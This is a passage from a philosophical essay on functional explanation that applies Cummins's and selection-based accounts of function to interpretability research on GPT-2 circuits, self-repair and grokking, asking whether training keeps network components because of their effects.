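2. Y is good for Z.
3. The people who produce X don't intend Y.
4. The members of Z don't recognise Y, or at least don't recognise that X causes it.
5. Y maintains X through a chain of causes that passes through Z.

The third and fourth conditions separate functional explanations from ordinary ones that cite people's intentions. Elster thought social scientists often established the first two conditions and took the fifth for granted.

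Cohen agreed that there must be some mechanism but denied that we have to know what it is. We can know that one thing explains another before we know how. In 1747, for example, the naval surgeon James Lind found that sailors with scurvy recovered when he gave them oranges and lemons, but nobody discovered vitamin C until the twentieth century. Cohen thought we could likewise support a consequence law by finding enough varied cases in which E occurs when it would lead to F and doesn't occur when it wouldn't.

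Elster answered that even a true consequence law may not explain anything, because a third factor could cause both E and the fact that E would lead to F. Suppose that when a Maring group is crowded, its pigs keep straying into the neighbours' gardens, and the quarrels turn into wars. Crowding also makes the neighbours' land worth having. Groups would then go to war whenever a war would bring them land they needed, but the prospect of land would not cause the wars.

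We could test this without knowing the mechanism in detail, so Cohen is right that we needn't always find the mechanism first. If crowded groups fought just as often when their neighbours' land was barren, the quarrels would be the better explanation. If they fought only when the land was good, that would favour Cohen's sort of explanation. But this test requires many groups that are alike except in how much they stand to gain from a war, and an anthropologist may not have them.

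Andrew Vayda, one of the anthropologists who had explained the wars by their benefits, later shared much of Elster's worry. He wrote in 1989 that the warriors' gains have, by themselves, "no necessary explanatory import". He then looked for a mechanism, and found that the Maring were short of land in the 1950s and had consciously acted on the shortage. Mitchell takes this to support the claim that redistributing land was the function of at least some of the wars. Cohen could agree, because he counted people's purposes among the mechanisms that can underlie a functional explanation. By Elster's third and fourth conditions, though, these wars have an intentional explanation and not a functional one.

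Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have modelled a mechanism closer to the one Elster asked for. In their model, groups with a certain custom survive better and split into new groups more often. The new groups inherit the custom, so it spreads even if nobody knows what it does. They used evidence from New Guinea to argue that their assumptions were realistic. Mitchell notes that this evidence isn't enough to show that the process took place there.

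## Functions as contributions to what a system can do

Cohen and Elster disagreed about how to explain a practice by its effects, but both assumed that such an explanation should show why the practice exists. Cummins complained in 1975 that philosophers of biology had made the same assumption about organs without defending it. He thought that when biologists say what an organ is for, they are mainly explaining how the organism does something.

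He distinguished two ways of explaining what a thing can do. To explain why some objects rise when we let go of them under water, we need only a general law about how hard water pushes up on submerged objects. But we explain an assembly line's ability to produce cars by dividing the work into simpler tasks, saying which worker or machine can do each, and describing how the tasks fit together. A worker may also be able to sing, but her function on the line is whichever ability we mention in explaining how the line produces cars. If the line also makes vans, she may have another function relative to its ability to produce vans.

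Cummins defines functions by this second kind of explanation. A part of a system has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if and only if:

1. the part is able to do F in that system, and
2. the analysis gives an appropriate and adequate explanation of how the system can do G, partly by citing the part's ability to do F.

For example, pumping is the heart's function relative to the usual analysis of how the circulatory system carries oxygen, food and wastes. We rarely mention this analysis because we take it for granted.

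Some earlier philosophers had defined a function as an effect that helps keep an organism in proper working order. Cummins objects that this definition is circular, because being in working order just means being able to perform one's functions. His own definition refers only to abilities. It also doesn't require the whole organism to have a function, although a bee could have one relative to an analysis of its hive.

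Condition 1 awkwardly implies that a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping, so it can't be failing to perform that function. We can still say that the heart lacks an ability that the usual analysis of circulation relies on.

### Leaving presence unexplained

Cummins already accepts the conclusion of the three arguments about future effects, so they are not objections to his account. He would explain a bee's ability to defend its hive in terms of its sting's ability to deliver venom. The bee and its sting have these abilities now, even if the bee never stings anything.

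He also avoids the definitional circle, because his definition of a function doesn't mention why the part is there. But an explanation of a capacity can be empty in a similar way. "Blood gets round the body because the body's parts perform their functions" explains little if their functions are whatever explains how blood gets round. The remedy is again to name the effects. The heart squeezes blood out, and its valves stop the blood from flowing back.

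Cummins avoids both problems by explaining what hearts contribute to what the body can do, but this doesn't explain why there are hearts.

### Whether anything can have a function

The definition doesn't restrict which capacity we analyse, so it seems to count too many effects as functions. The appendix, for example, contributes to people's capacity to get appendicitis, so this contribution seems to qualify as one of its functions. Cummins himself used this example against earlier accounts that didn't specify which of a system's activities count.

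His reply is that some analyses explain much more than others. He imagines someone analysing the "circulatory noise" that a mammal's body makes. Every part of the system makes its own sound, and the noise throbs faster when the heart beats faster. All of this is true, but the analysis explains a noise by smaller noises. According to Cummins, an analysis is more interesting to the extent that:

- the parts' abilities are less sophisticated than the ability we are explaining,
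- they are different in kind from it, and
- the parts have to work together in a complex way.

The explanation of how a computer solves logic problems by storing ones and zeros satisfies all three criteria well. The analysis of circulatory noise satisfies them poorly, so there is little point in talking about functions there. Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree, which he calls "philosophically disappointing".

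This deals with the thump, but not with harmful capacities that require a lot of organisation. A tumour's capacity to spread may depend on some cells breaking down the surrounding tissue and others causing blood vessels to grow. By these three measures, it deserves an analysis as much as digestion does. So causing blood vessels to grow would be a function of some of the tumour's cells, relative to its capacity to spread. A cancer researcher might accept this, since it doesn't imply that the cells benefit the patient. The example is a serious objection only if we expect a function to be something a part is *supposed* to do.

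### What interpretability researchers explain

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks mostly attribute functions in Cummins's sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as explaining what networks do by their internal representations and computations. The work it surveys examines single neurons, features, circuits or patterns across many neurons, usually to explain how a network produces some behaviour. In Cummins's terms, the network is the system, the behaviour is the capacity, and a circuit is a proposed analysis of that capacity.

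One of the best-known examples is a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). This language model from 2019 is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They called the task *indirect object identification* because Mary is the indirect object.

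Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. To measure the strength of this preference, Wang and colleagues compared the two names' *logits*, the scores that a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong one's. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

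A simple procedure would solve the task: list the names (Mary, John, John), discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 heads do roughly this, and sorted them into seven kinds:

| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and pick up its position |
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
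| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went", and so also pick up where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | At the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | At the end of the sentence, lower the logit of the name they attend to |
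| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are out of action |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output, using a method they called *path patching*. They took each head's activity on a similar sentence with three unrelated names and substituted it only along the direct route from that head to the output. Patching three of the heads greatly reduced the model's preference for "Mary". At the end of the sentence, these three heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59.

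This suggested that the heads copy whichever name they attend to. To check, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For these three heads, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues therefore called the three heads name movers.

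They also tested what information reaches the S-inhibition heads. They patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with activity from sentences in which the repeated name was in a different position. This did at least 88 per cent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, patching the earlier heads did less than 8 per cent as much damage. So the earlier heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, not which name it was.

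The induction heads show why Cummins makes functions relative to a capacity. An induction head would normally favour "went" after the second "John", because "went" followed the first. That prediction is useless here, but the head's output also indicates that "John" is a repeat. So the same head functions as a copier relative to the model's capacity to continue repeated text, and as a detector of repeated names relative to the model's capacity to find the indirect object.

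A component can also have a function in producing mistakes. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that discards repeated names should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. When they inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time instead of less than 1 per cent. If their explanation is right, detecting repeats helps to produce these errors as well as the usual correct answers, and both contributions count as functions under Cummins's definition.

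To test whether the circuit was enough for the task, the researchers replaced every head outside it with that head's average activity. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the preference for the right name. But they then looked for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently, and in the worst case the two differed by 3.09 logits. The whole model must have had ways of doing the task that the circuit left out. The researchers also didn't work out the role of the *MLPs*, the layers of neurons between the attention layers.

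### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, far less than expected if those heads supply the answer. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and picked out the eight heads that now affected the answer most, which they called backup name movers. Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the damage, and the behaviour of the rest varied.

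They suggested that the backups exist because of *dropout*, a training method that disables random parts of a network so that it learns to work without any particular one.

Researchers now call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. Later work has revised several parts of the account, including the role of the two negative name movers, which seemed to work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had speculated that these heads help the model to hedge its predictions. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them on ordinary text instead of sentences about Mary and John. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour, called *copy suppression*, accounted for 76.9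 per cent of the head's effect.

Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair. Normally, the name movers promote "Mary" and the negative heads partly cancel this. Without the name movers, there is less to cancel, so the negative heads suppress the right answer less. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. The backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, and more when the name movers stop.

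Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on general text in several families of models. They compared how much a head directly adds to the logit of the correct next token with how much that logit falls when the head is disabled. If the head adds 0.5 but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads, but it was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

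Part of self-repair comes from a rescaling step. Before a model calculates its logits, it rescales its activations according to their overall size. Removing an attention head often reduces that size, so the rescaling magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair, though they warn against treating the figure as precise. They had at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but came to think that much of it could be a by-product.

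They also found that the backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text when nothing is disabled. The name "backup" is therefore misleading if it suggests a component that works only when another fails. Dropout can't be necessary for self-repair in general, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

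More recent experiments suggest that self-repair involves more than rescaling or weaker suppression. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers disabled ten heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. The model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from other components increasing their support for the right answer. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block of a vision model with making an equally large but unrelated change. How much the rest of the network compensated depended on what the block had been computing, not on the size of the change. This doesn't show that the network contains parts whose purpose is repair, because copy suppression also depends on what the missing head was doing, yet happens for other reasons.

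### Mattering without a known role

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's *causal relevance* from its *causal role*. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its role is the operation it performs. Cutting the fuel line or removing the spark plugs will stop a car, but we can't tell from the car stopping that the fuel line carries petrol and the spark plugs ignite it.

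Their example from biology is the zebra finch, a songbird. If researchers suddenly silence a certain region of its brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing later recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits that the region feeds into. The immediate effect therefore makes the region look more important to singing than it is. Self-repair can have the opposite effect, making an important head look dispensable.

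Whether a component counts as relevant can depend on how researchers disable it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons' outputs to zero and replacing them with outputs recorded on other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Setting an output to zero can put the network in a state that no real text would produce, so the damage may come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the neuron's contribution.

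Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's role by stating what operation it performs and predicting which other parts should and shouldn't change when we interfere with it. The test of position against name did something like this. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) applies the idea to self-repair by altering two of the name movers to different degrees. Ten heads of the published circuit come later in the network and could respond, while ten come too early to be affected.

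Even a well-tested description of a component's role may be too narrow. In sentences about Mary and John, the negative name movers lower the logit of the right name. Tests on ordinary text showed that they suppress copying much more generally, and that this improves the model's predictions overall.

### More than one good analysis

Cummins's definition refers to *an* adequate analysis, and there may be several. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

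They first found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical operation, such as "and" or "or", in a way that matched its activity. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations that fitted perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues also started from a procedure and looked for it in the network. One way to compute "exclusive or" is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. They counted a procedure as present if changing one of its intermediate results always had the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. Both procedures passed this test, and together they could be matched to the network in 159 ways.

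Having two circuits for one task needn't be a problem, since a full description can mention both, just as it would mention both of a person's kidneys. The difficulty is that the interpretations disagree about what the same neurons compute. On Cummins's account, a neuron could have the function of computing "and" relative to one analysis and "or" relative to another. This is consistent, but it means that we can't ask what the neuron computes without specifying an analysis.

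Larger networks can leave more room for choice between interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

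These are toy networks, and nobody can check every circuit in a language model, but researchers can look for two different circuits that each reproduce a behaviour almost as well as the whole model does. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) counts the circuit for a behaviour as non-unique if two such circuits exist, and calls the non-uniqueness *strong* if they share few connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports differently structured circuits that work interchangeably in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. It interprets them as versions of one mechanism. That is less worrying than if they computed the answer in incompatible ways.

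Méloux and colleagues point out that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict or control a network. We can predict the small network's answers with any of the 85 circuits. But someone who says "this neuron is for computing 'and'" usually doesn't just mean that the description is convenient.

### From what a component does to why it is there

Suppose that researchers have dealt with all these problems and know exactly what a component contributes to some behaviour. It is tempting to go one step further:

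1. Disabling this component harms the behaviour.
2. So the component helps to produce the behaviour.

Therefore, the component is there because it helps to produce the behaviour.

The step from 1 to 2 is often reasonable, if the researchers have ruled out side effects of disabling the component. The conclusion doesn't follow from 2. If somebody lost their nose, their glasses would fall off, but that isn't why people have noses. Similarly, the induction heads help GPT-2 small find the indirect object, but they also help with repeated text, so the model might have had them even if its training text had never required it to find indirect objects.

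Disabling the name movers did little harm to the model's answers, but they may still be there because they move names. Similarly, a person can lose one kidney and stay healthy, even though kidneys are there because they remove wastes.

McDougall and colleagues found that the copy-suppressing head reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence, whereas most other heads increase it. They say that this effect may be incidental, so the head may not be there to curb overconfidence. They set out to explain what such heads do, not why they form.

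McDougall and colleagues offer three theories about why the negative heads form. The heads may form because they reduce overconfidence, because other heads copy words too readily, or because some models, including GPT-2 small, use the same numbers to read tokens in and to score them at the output, which tends to make a model repeat the current word. All three theories are compatible with the same account of what the head does in the finished model. They suggest looking at checkpoints to choose between the theories, for example to see whether the negative heads form at the same time as the copying they suppress.

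## Whether training selects components for their effects

The theories about why negative heads form all concern training, because training set the heads' weights. To say that such a head is there *because* of one of its effects, we need to know whether training can make a component's effect a reason for its presence.

Developers fix the number of attention heads before training, so each head exists regardless of what it ends up doing. When we ask why a network has an induction head, we are asking why one head came to have weights that make it copy repeated text, and why those weights stayed that way.

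### What a training step responds to

In gradient descent with weight decay, the computer replaces each weight *w* at every step with

*w − η(∂L/∂w + λw)*

Here *L* is the loss on the examples used at that step, *η* is the step size and *λ* is the strength of weight decay. The derivative *∂L/∂w* is the rate at which the loss would change if *w* increased slightly and every other weight stayed the same. If it is negative, a slightly larger *w* would lower the loss, so the rule pushes *w* up. The term *λw* pulls *w* towards zero whatever effect the weight has on the loss.

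The derivative measures how the loss on these examples would change if one weight in the current network were slightly different. The computer can calculate this without waiting to see what the network does later, so each step can be explained by a disposition the network already has. That disposition comes before the step and exists whether or not the loss later falls. It isn't redundant, since a different derivative would have produced a different step. Many training programs use variants such as Adam, which average the derivatives from recent steps, but this only adds past dispositions to the explanation.

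Without weight decay, gradient descent follows a consequence law like Cohen's, in which a weight rises if raising it slightly would lower the loss. Elster objected that a third factor might cause both the event (here, the weight's rise) and the disposition (that raising the weight slightly would lower the loss). We can rule that out in gradient descent because the program calculates the derivative and uses it to set the step.

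The loss is an average over many examples, and different examples may push a weight in opposite directions. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, point out that the weight can then settle at a compromise. So an induction head that helps with "The Dursleys" and hurts with "Mrs Potter" can keep its weights if it helps more than it hurts across the training text.

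### A component with one adjustable number

Suppose that a component always does the same thing and a single number *g* sets how strongly it does it. At *g* = 0 it contributes nothing, and at *g* = 1 it does its job fully. Let the loss be (1 − *g*)²/2, let weight decay add 0.1*g*²/2, and let the step size be 0.1. Each step then replaces *g* with

*g* − 0.1 × (*g* − 1 + 0.1*g*) = 0.89*g* + 0.1

Starting from 0.1, *g* rises to 0.189 after the first step and about 0.268 after the second. It reaches about 0.90 after 40 steps and settles near 0.909, where weight decay subtracts about 0.009 at every step and the loss term adds the same amount. The component persists because of its effect on the loss, since without that effect it would immediately start to shrink.

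Now suppose another component takes over this component's whole function, so that changing *g* no longer affects the loss. Only weight decay then changes *g*, shrinking it by 1 per cent a step, so it halves in about 69 steps. Without weight decay, *g* would stay where it was, and the component would be a vestige, present because of an effect it no longer has.

Griffiths proposed to measure "recent" selection by how long a useless trait takes to shrink noticeably, and here we can calculate that time. If the component did nothing useful for 300 steps, weight decay would shrink it to about 5 per cent of its former strength. If it is still strong, it must have been doing something useful in the meantime, though we couldn't conclude this without weight decay.

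A disposition, not an outcome, explains why a training step happens. If the step size were 2, the first step would take *g* from 0.1 to 1.88 and raise the total of loss and decay from about 0.41 to 0.56. The reason for the step would still be that a *slight* increase in *g* would have lowered that total.

A derivative also measures only the effect of a slight change. Without weight decay, *g* settles at 1, where the derivative is zero, yet removing the component would raise the loss from 0 to 0.5. A zero derivative therefore doesn't show that a component is useless. It explains why the next step doesn't change *g*, but we need the earlier steps to explain how *g* reached 1.

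A rival component can take over gradually. Suppose a second component, of strength *h*, does the same job three times as efficiently, so that the loss is (1 − *g* − 3*h*)²/2, with the same weight decay on *g* and *h*. If *h* starts at zero, it grows until the second component supplies about 0.89 of the output, while *g* falls from 0.909 to about 0.10. The second component causes this fall, because the more of the job it does, the less error remains and the less the loss term counteracts the decay of *g*. Two equally efficient components would share the job, at about 0.48 each. Without weight decay, a first component that had already reached 1 would prevent the second from growing, because no error would remain.

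A real component may consist of thousands of weights, some of which also belong to other components, and changing them alters what the component does as well as how strongly it does it. Shrinkage can also be much slower. With a decay strength of 0.1 and a step size of 0.0003, which are ordinary values for a language model, an unsupported weight would take about 23,000 steps to halve. Developers usually reduce the step size as training goes on, so a component that becomes useless late in training may hardly shrink before training ends.

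### Circuits that displace one another

Something like this displacement occurs in small transformers that learn modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Their main network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. It got nearly all the other sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

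The finished network turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating round a circle. It uses five of 56 possible frequencies, where the frequency is how many times the angle goes round as the number runs from 0 to 112. Removing any one of the five from the outputs made the loss much worse, while removing everything else in the outputs cut the loss by 70 per cent.

Once they knew how the finished network worked, Nanda and colleagues could look for the same mechanism earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies from the outputs and measured the loss on the training sums. This does little harm to a network that relies on memorised answers, because those are spread over all the frequencies, but it does serious harm to one that relies on rotation. They found three phases:

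- Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training sums.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation circuit formed and the weights shrank overall, but answers to unseen sums stayed poor.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers, the weights shrank sharply, and answers to unseen sums suddenly improved.

Each pass through the training data was a single step, with a step size of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1. At those settings, a weight that the loss gradient didn't maintain would halve in about 690 steps and shrink to about 1 per cent of its size over the 4,600 steps of the last phase. Weight decay was therefore fast enough to remove the memorised answers.

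To explain why the loss stopped maintaining them, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the rotation circuit is slower to learn but more *efficient*, meaning it produces equally large logits with smaller weights. They simulated this with two fixed tables of answers, one correct for every sum and the other only for the training sums, and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each. When the fully correct table was more efficient but slower to learn, it eventually replaced the other. When it was less efficient, it never grew. When the two were equally quick to learn, there was no delay.

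A network that memorises has to store more for every new example, while one that learns a rule can apply it to new examples unchanged. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorising would be more efficient when the training set was small enough. They took networks that had learned to add every pair of numbers and continued training them on only a small part of the sums. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the omitted sums fell to nearly zero, an effect they call *ungrokking*. As they had also predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect this size. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs reached intermediate accuracy on unseen sums, including one that got 83 per cent of them right.

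Ungrokking helps to show what training had kept the rotation circuit for. The circuit still answered the smaller set of sums correctly. It could also answer the omitted sums, but this didn't preserve it, because those sums no longer contributed to the derivative. Training retains a circuit for getting the *training* examples right with small weights. When there are many examples, a general rule does this well, so the network can also answer unseen sums. That ability is a by-product of training, although it is why the circuit interests researchers.

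The role of weight decay is less certain. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have seen grokking without it, and suggest that gradient descent favours efficient circuits for some other reason. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked without weight decay while the overall size of their weights kept rising, so neither weight decay nor shrinking weights can be necessary for grokking.

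*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) goes further and argues that weight decay compresses a network after grokking but doesn't drive the generalisation itself. When the researchers switched off weight decay in a network that had already grokked a task about nested brackets, accuracy fell by only 0.009. The network's general method could therefore persist without weight decay, as *g* does in the worked example, but the experiment started too late to show what made the network learn that method.

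Other recent results mostly fit the efficiency account. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every run that grokked ended with smaller weights (overall size 13.1 to 26.7) than every run that only memorised (35.6 to 150). Across 297 runs that grokked, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that the time to grok was proportional to the strength of weight decay to the power −0.64, so doubling the decay shortened the time by about 36 per cent. If the time depended only on how fast unsupported weights shrink, doubling the decay would have halved it.

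The effect also depends on the training method. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), stronger weight decay clearly sped up grokking with two optimisers but not with a third. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tried to use the time that memorising and generalising each take to predict the network size at which grokking begins. The experiments that varied weight decay could test this prediction in only 19 of 42 combinations, and it added nothing to a simpler model based on decay strength and the number system. Even so, Barez and colleagues present grokking as a competition between circuits.

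All of this concerns small networks with one task. Varma and colleagues warn that their explanation assumes two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between, whereas a language model has many circuits that each contribute something different. They also cite a suggestive result about induction heads, which support learning from context. Without weight decay, this learning later gave way to reliance on information stored in the weights, but with weight decay it stayed strong.

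### Whether this counts as selection

In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), Erden and Faltings describe training as a form of selection. They say that a network starts with many random weight patterns, and that gradient descent amplifies those that reduce the error and diminishes the rest. They admit that nothing then generates new variation, so this would be a single round of selection, unlike evolution.

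The *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018, is that a large random network contains small "winning tickets", whose starting values happen to suit them to training. Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the others to their original starting values and trained again. The reduced network often did as well as the full one, but it did worse if they gave the remaining weights new random starting values. This result shows that starting values matter. It doesn't show that ordinary training works by keeping some parts and discarding others, though it may seem to, because Frankle and Carbin removed the weights themselves instead of gradient descent doing so, and the winning tickets still needed training before they could do the task.

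The frequencies in the addition network are a clearer example of candidates. Its random starting weights contain a little of all 56, and the finished network uses five. Varma and colleagues think the starting weights may influence which frequencies it ends up using. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) applies the Darwinian slogan to modular addition in its title. Nanda and colleagues also found a sixth frequency in the part of the network that reads the numbers, though later parts seem to make little use of it. It could be a losing candidate that training didn't fully remove, or it could have some small use that they didn't detect.

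However, gradient descent adjusts one network, without copying it or building variants to see which does best. It calculates how small changes to the network would affect its performance, then changes it in the direction that would improve performance. A component can even start to grow before it has any effect. In the worked example, a component at *g* = 0 contributes nothing, yet the first step takes it to 0.1. Past effects can't explain this, because the component had none; the step depends on the effect it would have if *g* changed.

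*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) considers a related objection, that the changes in gradient descent aren't random because the gradient biases them. It replies that such processes still meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection (roughly, things vary, some variants do better, and the variations carry over), though it wouldn't call them natural selection. The reply addresses biased variation but not growth that comes before any effect.

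The worked example exaggerates how easily a component can develop from nothing. An attention head needs some weights to read information and others to write it. If both sets were zero, changing either alone would make no difference, so every derivative would be zero and the head could never start learning. Real heads begin with small random weights, and the stronger one set already is, the faster the other can grow. Varma and colleagues used the same effect in their simulation to make one circuit slower to learn. A head that is already slightly useful therefore has an advantage, as the selection account requires. Once the head is established, training on the loss preserves it because of what it now does.

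We also need to say what the population is, and writers who compare training to evolution disagree about this. *Evolution-Inspired Sample Competition for Deep Neural Network Optimization* (2026) takes it to be the training examples, and says that ordinary training lacks competition between individuals. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) takes it to be groups of weights, whose fitness is their relative contribution to learning given the network's current state. We can't settle this mathematically. According to *Direct From Darwin* (2026), Steven Frank has shown that one general equation covers natural selection, gradient descent and Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The equation therefore also covers cases we wouldn't normally call selection from a population, such as a doctor revising a diagnosis.

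Garson's account requires a population of rivals, but not copying. Weight decay alone doesn't provide rivals, because it shrinks each weight by the same percentage whatever happens to the others, much as the sea wears down scattered rocks. A component also doesn't gain a function merely by growing stronger, just as a synapse doesn't under Hebb's rule. But components that reduce the same errors, such as *g* and *h*, do affect whether the others are retained.

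The relevant population would have to be small. Garson considers a region of the hippocampus with about 250,000 neurons of one type, and supposes that each contacts 10,000 others. Only about 8 per cent of the possible pairs would interact, so he looks at synapses competing for the same target rather than treating the whole region as a population. In a network, the equivalent would be the components that could reduce the same part of the loss. The rotation circuit plausibly passes this test, because the memorising circuit weakened as the rotation circuit grew. An induction head would pass only if its growth held back a competing component. But Garson offers his theory as an account of biological functions, so he needn't accept either conclusion about an artefact.

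González de Prado and Saborido think selection happens when something reinforces items because of their effects, which doesn't require a population. An examiner can select candidates for an award even if only one person applies, as long as that person wouldn't have received it if they had failed. The loss maintains a useful component and lets a useless one decay, which seems to count as selection in this sense.

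A marble settles at the bottom of a bowl without being selected for anything. González de Prado and Saborido exclude it because no separate mechanism controls its movement, whereas the pancreas is a separate mechanism that controls blood sugar. The value of *g* also settles, at 0.909, but the training program is separate from the weights it adjusts. Unlike a pancreas, the program isn't part of the system it regulates, so training isn't self-regulation in their sense. But they also accept that a gardener, who isn't part of the garden, selects flowers, so a selector can be outside the system.

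On Bigelow and Pargetter's theory, a component's function depends on what it tends to do now. At *g* = 0.909, the component's effect gives it a propensity to be kept, because if it weakened slightly, the next training steps would restore it. At *g* = 0, it has no effect to give it that propensity, and the disposition to strengthen it belongs to the whole training set-up. If another component takes over the job, the first loses its function at once, although it will still have half its strength 69 steps later. Applying the theory this way assumes that being kept by gradient descent is a way of being selected, so the theory doesn't settle whether it is.

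I think training can support a functional explanation of why a component persists. If an attention head's weights would have decayed had the head not copied repeated text, then copying explains why they are still there, whether or not we call the process selection. We need a different explanation for why the weights first grew, based on what a stronger head would have done. These explanations apply to one head in one network, so they don't depend on Garson's claim that selection explains only what a population contains.

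### The designers' purposes

Developers train a language model because they want it to write, answer questions or do some other job. On the prior-plan account, that job is the function of the network as a whole. Developers choose the loss as a stand-in for what they want, and gradient descent responds only to the loss.

If training gives components functions, those functions can differ from the designer's purpose. Suppose someone wants a network that can add, not one that has merely memorised some of the sums. Early in training, gradient descent still strengthens the memorising circuit because that circuit lowers the loss. On this view, memorising is the circuit's function, even though the designer doesn't want it.

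To distinguish what two components are for, we need to know how each lowered the loss. A training program is for lowering the loss, so on Millikan's idea of derived functions, everything it shapes might be for that too. But this would give an induction head and a name mover the same function, and we couldn't conclude from this that one is for copying repeated text and the other for moving names.

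Developers also select among finished networks. They may train several, release the best and make thousands of copies of it, so the process involves variation, competition and copying. This selection explains why people use one network rather than another, but it explains why that network has a particular component only if the component helped it get chosen. If all the candidates had induction heads, for example, their presence didn't affect which network the developers chose.

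People can also give a component a purpose after training. Suppose engineers find a feature that is active when a model is about to write insecure code, and they start using it to trigger a warning. The feature is now for warning them, just as the stone that fell into a mosaic came to be for telling the time. If they keep an old model for that warning, the warning's usefulness will help explain why the feature still exists, but not why training produced it.

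## Testing whether a component is present because of its role

Training can preserve a component because of what it does, but this doesn't show that any particular component is there for that reason. Researchers usually study a finished network, in which they can see what a component does now but not what earlier versions of it did. It is then tempting to reason like this:

1. This attention head copies repeated text.
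2. Copying repeated text is useful, so training must have kept the head for that.

Therefore, the head is there because it copies repeated text.

The only evidence for step 2 is that the head exists and does something useful, so using step 2 to explain why the head exists is circular. Unlike the definitional circle, this *evidential* circle doesn't make the explanation empty. The explanation may be true, but giving it adds no reason to believe it. Naming the effect doesn't help, because we have already named it.

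### Spandrels and cuckoos

In 1979, Richard Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused their fellow biologists of reasoning in much this way. Their article, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, begins with St Mark's cathedral in Venice. Any dome set on round arches leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. The artists at St Mark's filled these spaces with mosaics, which fit so well that a visitor might wrongly think the architect put the spaces there to hold them.

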